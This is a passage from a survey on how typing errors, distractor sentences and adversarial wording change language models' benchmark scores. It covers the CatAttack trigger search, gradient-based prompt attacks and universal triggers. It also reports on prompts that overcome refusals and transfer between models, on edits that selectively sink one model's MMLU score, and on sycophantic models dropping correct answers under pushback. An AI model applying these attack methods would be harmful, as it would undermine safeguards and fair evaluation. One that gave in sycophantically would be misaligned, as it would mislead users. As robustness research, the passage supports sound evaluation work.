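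Small drops in score can reorder a ranking when models are close together. A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even the slightest change. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, averaged 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, 0.82 after typing errors and 0.63 after padding with line breaks. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.94, so typing errors typically did about as much as three such swaps. Much smaller drops could reorder a leaderboard that separates models by a fraction of a point.

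The effects of edits also compound. Some pairs of edits lowered Qwen 3 8B's score on MMLU by about 45 points, and the order of the two edits affected the result. Real messages often have several faults at once, so pairs may be closer to everyday use than single edits are, although some pairs, such as splitting words at random and then putting the text in quotation marks, are unlikely in practice.

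Reasoning step by step before answering, which could let a model restate a garbled question to itself, helped Claude Opus 4.5 a little. On three kinds of word damage, accuracy fell by 2.79 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The difference is statistically reliable, since the comparison covers more than 80,000 questions, but it removes only about a seventh of the drop. GPT-5, acting as a judge, also rated the reasoning slightly worse on damaged prompts. Better reasoning went with more correct answers, which suggests that some of the damage happens before the reasoning can correct it.

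### How much comes from the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are graded rather than from the models. Many older tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers and count the most probable one as its choice, without checking a written response. Others look for an exact string. Both methods may mark a right answer wrong, because a new prompt template can lead the model to give that answer in a different form.

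To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the answers in the traditional way and with another language model as the judge. The clearest case is Google's Gemma 2 on the harder part of ARC. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when scored by answer probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when a judge read the responses. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge.

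The grader doesn't have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional rules already recognised equivalent expressions, and they gave almost the same rank correlation as a language-model grader (both about 0.96). So the problem is crude rules, and the very large swings in early studies are suspect wherever the scoring used answer probabilities or strict matching.

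*Brittlebench* avoids the worst of this by letting the model write freely and then grading only the letter it places inside an answer tag, so a synonym can't be mistaken for an error. But a response with no readable tag can't earn a point. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% after padding with quotation marks and 12.8% after padding with line breaks. Blind guessing on questions with four or five options would score 20 to 25%. A model that was merely confused about the science would not score so far below chance, so many of its responses probably contained no usable letter. This is a serious problem for a program that reads only the tag, but much less of one for a person who reads the whole response.

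The results on the two benchmarks with free answers are even less reliable. On HumanEval, word damage took Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the models copied the broken spacing into their code, where a stray space inside a name stops the program from running. The meaning check covered only the multiple-choice questions, and splitting words in a programming task probably changes the task. On GSM8K, the same model scored 53.8% before any edit, and adding text to the prompt raised its score by 11.8 points. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, whose work on typing errors is discussed below, got 92 to 95% from Llama 3.3 70B on clean samples of the same benchmark. This gap of about 40 points between two laboratories' set-ups is larger than any change that rewording caused in the model's GSM8K score, so the drops on that benchmark are weak evidence about its arithmetic.

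The best evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. For that comparison, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which they couldn't extract an answer, and the three edits that damage words still lowered the model's score by 2.79 points. In the main results, the same edits lowered it by between 4.3 and 6.5 points. Unreadable answers may explain part of the difference, but so may the weighting, since the main results count each benchmark equally regardless of how many questions it has.

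Hua and colleagues' own human check also counts against the stronger form of their conclusion. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On GPQA, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong for only 52% of the questions. On the other 48%, Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. Across all six benchmarks, the answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates have minimal impact. One odd answer in 12 is enough to break perfect agreement, and gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the averages. But someone who asks a single question can still get a wrong answer because of the template, even if the average barely changes.

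The ranking results are also less reassuring when the models are close in ability. On GPQA, the correlation with a judge was 0.90 for all seven models but 0.50 for the four open ones, probably because the commercial models stay near the top whatever the template.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question. *Brittlebench* also found that paraphrasing had little effect, except on GPT-5. For strong models, a clean rewording usually has a small effect on the average score, and the large effects in older studies were due in large part to the scoring. This conclusion doesn't extend to damaged words, which Hua and colleagues didn't test.

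### Typing errors in a newer model

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, several open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the newest model in these experiments. Their edits, which look milder than those in *Brittlebench*, alter one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. As a control, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt without damaging any word.

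Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.4's score with reasoning turned off fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard errors and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With reasoning set to high, its score fell from 90.5% to 75.8% with keyboard errors and to 81.8% with swapped letters. Fillers barely changed the open models' scores. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, scored 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters.

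Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, which is the opposite of what Romanou and colleagues found with Claude, but the evidence for amplification is thin. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, so each average covers 400 questions. Keyboard errors lowered the reasoning mode's average by 5.4 points more than the other mode's. If the four averages were independent, that gap would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. Using the same questions in both modes should make the true error somewhat smaller, but chance could still explain the gap. On one benchmark, reasoning halved the loss from keyboard errors. The Claude result comes from a far larger sample, but it also involves a different model and different edits.

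Some of these edits also change the question. The program can swap the digits of a number, and a model that then solves the altered problem correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues looked at GSM8K problems that four open models had solved in their clean form. When swapped letters or digits altered a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when the swaps left the numbers intact. The 77% is partly due to this flaw in the test. The 33% is closer to a measure of actual brittleness, and it is high for errors in a tenth of the words.

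Numbers can't fully explain why these drops are larger than the ones in *Brittlebench*, which come from heavier edits. Qwen3.5-9B also lost 17 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense where numbers seldom matter. The two studies use different models, benchmarks and prompts, and neither tests the other's edits. Until a study tests both kinds of edit, we can't say confidently how much a typing error lowers a model's score.

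Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the tokenizer, which breaks a misspelt word into unfamiliar pieces. Across 4,160 results from four open models, a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation was associated with nearly double the odds that a right answer became wrong. A direct test was less clear. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with keyboard errors and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a difference that chance could easily produce. It scored 68.2% with swapped letters, which broke up the tokens as much as keyboard errors did. Character confusions typical of scanned text fragmented the prompt most but did little harm. The researchers suggest that a model copes with fragments it has often seen but has trouble with rare ones. This explanation fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing the exceptions.

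Smaller studies support this finding but don't establish how large the effect is. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is concerned with people who represent themselves in court, put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word of legal problems. All three models did worse, by different amounts, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured how far an edit moves a network's internal numbers. Within two model families, it found that the smaller models reacted more to changes in the second half of a prompt and the larger ones to changes in the first half. Both the legal study and Zhu and colleagues used computer-generated errors, but people's typing errors follow habits that a random generator doesn't have. The documentation of *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such edits, warns that more natural errors written by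 a model may have different effects from synthetic ones.

### Attempts at repair

The correction by Zhou and colleagues, which subtracts a constant from one of the network's outputs, works only if edits push that output in a consistent direction. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive when its score is above zero. A favourable review scores 0.5, an unfavourable one scores −1, and typing errors lower every score by 0.8 on average. The favourable review drops to −0.3 and gets the wrong label. Adding 0.8 to every score brings it back to 0.5 and raises the unfavourable review from −1.8 to −1, so both labels are right. But the correction also applies to clean text, where it would raise a review at −0.5 to 0.3 and give it the wrong label. The constant therefore has to balance mistakes on edited text against mistakes on clean text. If typing errors pushed favourable reviews below zero and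 unfavourable ones above it, no constant could fix both.

Their theory explains why making a network less sensitive overall may not be enough. Suppose an edit shifts each of a module's *n* inputs by a random amount of at most *c*, and the module's output can change by at most γ times the distance its input moves. For *m* prompts, with probability at least 1 − φ, no output then moves further than

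*C* + *c*γ√(2*n* ln(2*m*/φ))

where *C* is the largest average shift on any of the prompts. Training can shrink γ and with it the second term, but *C* stays as a floor under the guarantee unless someone corrects the shift itself.

Zhou and colleagues tested this correction on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using classification tasks where the first token gives the answer. They report that it can improve accuracy on edited prompts without retraining the whole model or knowing the right answers. It didn't help on some tasks, and on a few, random edits improved performance even before the correction. The selection of tasks favours the method, because they kept only tasks on which the model scored at least 70% on clean prompts and lost more than 1% to the edits. The simplest version handles only two-way choices. The method is promising for repairing a classifier with a known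 weakness, but it is not yet suited to repairing a chatbot.

For longer responses, Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model instead (*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, 2026). They point out that a summary of an edited document can match the original summary almost everywhere but get a medical condition or a figure wrong, and that comparing the whole summaries would barely detect the difference. Their method divides both summaries into segments, matches them up and penalises the segments whose meaning has changed most. It also limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its starting point. They report more stable summaries under typing errors, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, with competitive quality on unedited text. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a commercial chatbot can't use it.

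Such a customer can clean up the prompt before sending it, but Zhu and colleagues had little success with this. With Llama 3.1 8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but lowered accuracy further when the errors were swapped letters. Asking the model to correct the prompt itself recovered half of the loss from keyboard errors on GSM8K. On BoolQ, the same request cut accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passages that the questions depended on. A purpose-built corrector restored the original word about two times in three, but the mistakes it made with high confidence cancelled the benefit. No corrector can fix a typing error that turns 12 pencils into 21, because both numbers are plausible.

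## Experiments that add irrelevant or misleading text

A tester can also add a sentence to a question without changing the original words. For the pencils question, the addition might be "Mia's brother has 7 crayons." The correct answer is still 39, so the tester can compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. Text that is irrelevant to the correct answer but may change the model's answer is called a distractor. This method avoids the garbled words and altered digits that complicate tests with typing errors. Its weakness is that a reader may reasonably think the added sentence matters.

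### A false lead in the passage

In 2017, Jia and Liang used this design to test models that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by copying a phrase from the text. Their program changed a few words of the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any statement that contradicted the correct answer, and the program added what remained to the end of the paragraph. For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and one model changed its answer from John Elway, which was correct, to Jeff Dean.

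When the program chose the most damaging sentence for each question, the average score of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. When one approved sentence was chosen at random, the average fell to 46.6, a loss of almost 29 points. People lost 3.4 points under the same random choice.

Jia and Liang call this weakness "overstability". Unlike the image networks of Szegedy and colleagues, which reacted to changes that didn't matter, these models missed changes that were important. They treated a sentence that shared words with the question as if it answered it. The added text didn't even have to be grammatical. When a search program assembled ten words from the question and a list of common words, the average score of four of the models dropped to 6.7. All of these models were small, specialised networks, so their scores are weak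 evidence about a modern chatbot.

### Irrelevant facts in school arithmetic

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested general-purpose language models the same way in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one prompting method had solved and inserted an irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne needs tickets for three fairground rides, and they added that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

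Prompted with one worked example, OpenAI's Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. A common mistake was to use the irrelevant number in the calculation. Shi and colleagues also report a stricter score, which credits a problem only if the model solves every altered version of it. Codex scored 6% on this measure, partly because their sample of 4,000 altered problems has about 40 versions of each original. A model with an independent 97% chance of solving each version would score only about 30%.

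Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was off topic, such as a remark about someone's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer among 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%, so the right answer was Codex's most common one on many of the problems it got wrong in a single attempt.

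### Clauses that only seem to matter

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the irrelevant text harder to recognise. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but requires no operation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

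The table gives accuracy in percent. For the middle column, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that does affect the answer, such as a further change in the price of a phone call.

| Model | Standard problems | With a further relevant clause | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 80.7 | 30.0 |
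| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 53.8 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 18.0 |

The middle column helps show whether scores fell only because the problems were longer. A relevant clause makes a problem longer and usually adds work, yet it lowered GPT-4o's score by one point, while an irrelevant clause lowered it by 32. Length and difficulty probably explain part of the loss for the smaller models. Phi-3-mini lost 17 points with the relevant clause and 63 with the irrelevant one.

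Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models by giving them eight worked examples. Solutions to the same question with different numbers made little difference to some models but improved others a lot. Eight examples that each contained a different irrelevant clause didn't help Llama 3 8B or Phi-3. In Shi and colleagues' test, by contrast, a single example with an irrelevant clause raised Codex's score from 72.4% to 76.8%.

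### Reasoning models

The newest models in that table are the two o1 models from 2024. They are early reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. This should give a model a chance to identify and ignore irrelevant facts, but later studies have reached different conclusions about how much it helps.

*DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to problems from two multilingual arithmetic benchmarks. Ordinary models prompted to work step by step lost up to 40.7 percentage points, with one small Qwen model falling from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the problem, such as the number of crayons Mia's brother has. The paper studies low-resource languages, so the losses may not apply to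 English.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that reasoning gave no protection against a red herring. It tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without the red herring. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but they lost as much accuracy to the red herring as models with no reasoning mode. Because the models also differ in size and training, this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than a test of one model with reasoning switched on and off. An equal loss in percentage points is also a smaller share of a higher score. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 80% loses one in nine of its right answers, while one that falls from 50% to 40% loses one in five.

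*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1, and found that their reasoning often began with the irrelevant details, moved on to a simpler solution, then returned to the details and ended in a wrong answer. Longer reasoning doesn't always help, perhaps because it gives a model more chances to return to a distractor as well as to discard it.

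### CatAttack

People or templates supplied the distractors in these tests, but in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for sentences that would cause errors when added to any mathematics problem. Searching directly on a reasoning model is slow and expensive because it writes out its working for every attempt. Their method, CatAttack, therefore searches on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that does not produce such long working, and then applies the successful sentences to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family.

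They started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong unaltered. For each of the other 1,618, GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after the problem, V3 answered, and a third model compared the answer with the correct one. GPT-4o then revised the text based on the result, up to 20 times. V3 eventually gave a wrong answer on 574 problems (35%). R1 got about 114 (20%) of those 574 altered problems wrong.

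People then checked R1's apparent failures by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still had the same meaning as the original, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those. So only about half of the attacks that appeared to work had actually worked, even though GPT-4o had been told not to change the meaning and to criticise its own edits.

Rajeev and colleagues took three additions from the genuine cases, choosing ones that didn't depend on the problem. The first was advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings. The second, "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives," gave the method its name. The third was a question, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each to 225 new problems and compared the error rates with those on the unaltered problems.

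| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 3.0 times |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 times | 1.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.83 times |

The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's responses. The paper's abstract says the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but according to these figures it had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter.

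The headline claim that the triggers triple the error rate comes from the last column, and it is weaker than it looks. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% counts a problem as a failure if *any* of the three additions led to a wrong answer. The 1.5% appears to be the rate for a single attempt. If so, three attempts at an unaltered problem would produce at least one error up to 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. The real figures for three attempts at unaltered problems are probably lower, because errors tend to fall on the same hard problems. Without those figures, it is unclear how much of the tripling is due to the triggers. The columns for single triggers are better evidence, though doubling a rate of 1.5% means about three more wrong answers on 225 problems.

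The effect on response length is larger. The next table gives the share of responses that were more than a given number of times as long as the model's response to the original problem.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

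Longer responses take more time and cost more to produce, so an attacker could do harm without causing any wrong answers. But response length varies between runs of the same unaltered problem, so some responses would have doubled without the added text. Added text also doesn't always lengthen the working. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that the working was shorter when problems came with irrelevant context, such as a second, unrelated problem in the same message, than when the same problems were posed alone.

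### Suggestions and challenges

The question about 175 bears on the answer, so it isn't really a distractor. On one geometry problem with the answer 61, R1 answered correctly using 2,346 tokens. With the question added, it used 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions, wrote that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175" and answered 175.

A model should always ignore a distractor, but not always a user's suggestion, since the user may know something the model doesn't. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its users object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they object to nine right ones and six wrong ones, so an objection lowers the chance that the model was right from 90% to 60%. The model should then check its work, and keep its answer if the check gives the same result and the user has offered no argument. Researchers use the term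 sycophancy for giving in to a user without new evidence.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models through eight turns of pushback on multiple-choice questions. In the most common failure among the strong models, the written reasoning stayed correct throughout and reached the right option, but the model changed its final answer to a wrong letter. A grader that checks only the letter can't distinguish this from a case where the reasoning also went wrong.

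The form of the pressure also matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) applied five kinds of pressure to five models that handle images as well as text, and measured how often the models' reasoning gave way. With a single challenge, Mistral-Small-4 gave way 61.4% of the time on average, and the most resistant model 17.9%. A plain statement worked best, and an appeal to authority worked better than social pressure. Over several turns, social pressure worked better than authority. Three models gave way more often under repeated challenges than under a single one, but Grok-4.2-Reasoning gave way less often, falling from 37.1% to 10.9%.

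A model trained never to change its answers would pass any of these tests, but it would also keep its wrong answers when users correct them. A good test therefore has to challenge both right and wrong answers and count how many of each the model changes.

### Separating content from length

Adding a distractor makes a prompt longer, and the length alone might cause errors. Testers can check this by adding neutral text of equal length to another copy of each question. Suppose a model scores 95% on clean questions, 92% with neutral text and 80% with the distractor. Of the 15 points lost, 3 are due to length and 12 to the distractor's content, but a tester without the neutral-text version would attribute all 15 to the content.

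Measuring the smaller gap of 3 points reliably takes more questions. With 100 separate questions in each condition, the gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, the standard error is about 1.1 points.

Neutral text is hard to find. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) placed different kinds of text before simple factual prompts and measured the score that Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct next token. Text on an unrelated topic and random tokens both lowered the score slightly, except in the version trained to follow instructions. Related text could raise it. After a sentence about the language spoken in Russia, the model was more likely to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "Spanish" than with "love" or "football". A tester who uses related text as the neutral control may therefore help the model and overstate the distractor's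 effect.

Shi and colleagues' off-topic sentences come close to a control of this kind. Codex lost 14.3 points with them and 31.9 with on-topic ones, so at least 17.6 points seem to come from the content. Length probably accounts for much less than the remaining 14.3, because many off-topic sentences also contained a name and a number that the model could misuse. Zhu and colleagues inserted "um" fillers, which contained neither, and these barely changed the open models' scores.

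### Reasoning or pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues take the GSM-NoOp results as evidence that language models don't really reason. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a *novel* goal, and suspect that models instead match a question to similar ones from training and copy the steps. School problems that describe some items as different often require subtracting them, which would explain why the model subtracts the small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues also report that models tend to multiply when a problem mentions a "discount", whatever the context.

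There are three main replies. The first is that people get distracted too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and adults. The second is that it is reasonable to assume a problem's author mentioned a fact for a reason, and nearly every school exam rewards that assumption. The third is that some test items may be faulty. One GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The official answer, $60, ignores the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The donation doesn't change what the buyer paid, but a person could easily read the "if" as an instruction to take it into account.

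These views predict different results. If models are only matching patterns, they should make familiar-looking mistakes even on clear items, and telling them that some facts are irrelevant shouldn't help much. If they are making a sensible assumption about the writer, a warning should remove most of the errors, and people should make similar errors on the same items. If the items are at fault, the errors should cluster on items where human readers disagree about the answer.

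On clear items, the evidence favours Mirzadeh and colleagues. A stranger's shoe size plainly doesn't affect the price of a fairground ride, yet off-topic sentences of that kind lowered Codex's score by about 14 points. Telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant facts recovered only 5.4 of the 22.6 points it had lost overall. The kiwi problem isn't very ambiguous either, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* tested a later generation of models on simple counting questions written to look like famous puzzles. The models typically began their working by naming the puzzle, such as the Birthday Paradox.

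The comparison with people is less settled. Jia and Liang's volunteers lost far fewer points than the models on the same passages, but those were reading questions and the models are long obsolete. Mirzadeh and colleagues wouldn't expect a pupil who understood the mathematics to vary as much as the models do when only the names change, but they didn't test any pupils. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) criticized the paper, arguing that several of its smaller differences, such as the drop from the original GSM8K questions to the reworded ones, weren't statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions, but don't share those assumptions. The drops on GSM-NoOp are much larger. Even o1-preview's loss of 15.3 points is about four times the standard deviation of its scores across the generated test sets.

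These results show that the models have trouble deciding which facts to use, but they don't show that the models can't reason. A distracted adult who subtracts the small kiwis is still reasoning, but has made a mistake. The same models could handle an added clause when it was relevant, and GPT-4o and o1-preview did so with almost no loss of accuracy. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built arithmetic problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that these disrupted both the choice of steps and the arithmetic itself. Training on strong distractors improved accuracy, including on problems unlike those in the training set. Mirzadeh and colleagues had doubted that fine-tuning would easily fix the problem, but the fine-tuning experiment they report used harder problems, not irrelevant clauses.

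It is still unknown how much of the drop in accuracy on GSM-NoOp comes from ambiguous items like the donated loaves. Researchers could find out by giving the same problems to a group of adults, with and without a warning that some facts may be irrelevant. This would also test the claim that people fail in the same way.

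## Automated search for prompts that make a model fail

Most of the experiments described so far changed prompts by rule or at random and reported an average, which can hide failures that a search for the worst wording would find. Suppose a tester writes each question in ten ways, and the model answers every question correctly in nine wordings and incorrectly in one. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy is zero if the tester scores each question by its worst wording.

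Let *s*(*q*, *w*) be 1 if the model answers question *q* correctly in wording *w*, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the mean of *s* over all questions and wordings. The worst-case score is the mean, over the questions, of min_w *s*(*q*, *w*), the lowest score under any permitted wording. Comparing the scores of ten fixed templates could miss a low worst-case score. If the model fails each question under exactly one template, and the failures are spread evenly, every template scores 90% even though the worst-case score is 0.

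A company can use a model's average error rate to estimate how many of its customers' questions will get a wrong answer. The worst case matters more when someone can choose the wording, or when a single wrong answer would be harmful and many people will ask the same question in their own words.

### Worst-prompt performance

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) mainly measured how well a model responds to the wording of a request that it handles worst. They took varied user requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand so that all eleven versions were fluent and meant the same thing. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's response with one of its own and estimated the chance that the model's was better, so 50% means the two were judged equally good.

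Llama 2 70B averaged 29.2% across the eleven wordings, but scored 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best. Larger Llama models had better averages (19.5%, 24.0% and 29.2% for the three sizes), but their scores varied no less with wording. The standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 points for the smallest model and 15.6 for the largest.

The worst score depends on how many wordings the tester tries. For Llama 2 70B, it was 21.0% with two wordings, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven. The eleventh wording still lowered the score by half a point, so the true worst case is probably below 9.4%, although Cao and colleagues say that the score converges quickly.

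They also found that the worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. All three Llama models shared the same worst wording in only 2% of cases, compared with the 0.8% (1/11²) expected from picking at random among eleven wordings. The two Gemma models agreed in 13% of cases, compared with 9% by chance. They could not predict the worst wording from the text's probability under the model or from the model's internal activations. When Llama 2 70B had to choose between its best and worst wordings, it picked the better one 59% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

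Cao and colleagues conclude that the worst prompts differ from model to model and are hard to identify in advance. Luck could produce some of the same results. If the lowest of eleven scores often reflects one poor response or one harsh grade, two models will seldom share a worst wording, and nothing in the prompt will predict which wording scores lowest. Grading new responses to the same wordings would separate the two explanations, because a real weakness would lower the score again. Either way, a tester who wants to find a model's worst prompt has to try many candidates.

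### Searching by trial and by gradient

Take a question *x* with correct answer *y*, and let *S*(*x*) be the set of permitted variants. The search looks for

*x*\* = argmax over *x*′ in *S*(*x*) of −log *p*(*y* | *x*′)

where *p*(*y* | *x*′) is the probability that the model gives the right answer to variant *x*′. To make the model state a particular falsehood ŷ, the tester maximises log *p*(ŷ | *x*′) instead.

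The simplest method makes random edits to a prompt and keeps those that make the right answer less likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to the pencils question, 39, with probability 0.80. The program swaps two letters in "gives" and the probability drops to 0.76, so it keeps the edit. It then drops a letter from "boxes" and the probability rises to 0.78, so it undoes that edit. It continues until a wrong answer becomes the most likely one or it runs out of attempts. This method can get stuck when two edits lower the probability only in combination, because the program discards the first before trying the second.

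The method works without access to the network's weights, but it needs a score that responds to small changes in the prompt. If the company that runs the model reports probabilities, one query per edit is enough. A tester who sees only text has to estimate the probability by sending the same prompt repeatedly, and distinguishing 0.80 from 0.76 with reasonable confidence takes about 850 responses to each version.

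A program with access to the weights can skip most of this trial and error. It computes the gradient *g* of the error with respect to a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token), as Goodfellow and colleagues did with pixels. Swapping a token with embedding *e* for one with embedding *e*′ should raise the error by about (*e*′ − *e*)·*g*. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, *g* is (3, −1), and the current token is at (0.2, 0.5). A candidate at (0.4, 0.1) has an estimated effect of 0.2 × 3 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 1.0, and one at (0.3, 0.9) has an effect of −0.1 by the same estimate, so the program ranks the first candidate higher.

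For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one gradient calculation estimates the effects of about five million possible token swaps, so the program can rank them. These estimates are accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. The program therefore runs the model on the highest-ranked swaps, keeps the one that worsens the model's output most, and repeats the process.

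HotFlip (Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2017) used gradients in this way to choose edits that fool text classifiers. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues looked for universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that cause the same failure when added to many different inputs. The search adds up the error over a batch of examples instead of using just one. AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020) used gradients instead to find tokens that help a model give answers it has already learned.

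Nothing in these formulas rewards readable text, so a search with few limits often ends with a string of unrelated tokens.

### Transfer from one model to another

Companies that sell access to a model seldom let outsiders see its gradients, so a tester can run the search on an open model and then try the resulting prompts on the closed one. Testing the closed model only requires sending text and reading the replies. CatAttack used a similar approach to save time, searching on DeepSeek V3 and testing the results on the slower R1.

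Adversarial prompts transfer best between closely related models. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) developed prompts to overcome refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, and these succeeded on all 50 test requests. With up to 25 prompts per request, the success rate was 98% on the larger Llama 3.3 70B but only 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A failed transfer is weak evidence that the closed model is robust, since the closed model may have weaknesses that the open one doesn't share.

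### Lowering one model's benchmark score

Because adversarial edits transfer only partly between models, someone can look for edits that make one model fail but not its competitors. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, using 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, five for each of its 57 subjects. They used three open models of similar size, one as the target and two as references. They ran two attacks from Morris and colleagues' TextAttack toolkit, one that replaced words and one that altered letters. Both attacks changed the question or the instruction but not the four answer options, and both used the probabilities that the target gave to those options.

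Under the toolkit's usual limits, the attacks lowered every model's accuracy. Replacing words to mislead Qwen2 7B reduced its accuracy by 22 percentage points and that of the other two models by 8 and 9. Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a rule that an edit counts only if the target model answers wrongly and both reference models answer correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent under that rule.

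| Target and type of edit | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59 | 74 | 69 |
| Mistral, words | 46 | 74 | 71 |
| Mistral, letters | 47 | 75 | 69 |
| Llama, letters | 59 | 75 | 63 |
| Qwen, words | 51 | 47 | one subject only |

Dubrovsky and colleagues report model accuracy rather than attack success rates. Replacing words lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59% to 46%, a net loss of about 22% of its correct answers. Qwen lost about 36%, enough to move it from first place to below Mistral. Larger size didn't protect Qwen2 7B in a separate test, where its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% while a smaller Qwen2 model's rose from 58% to 62%.

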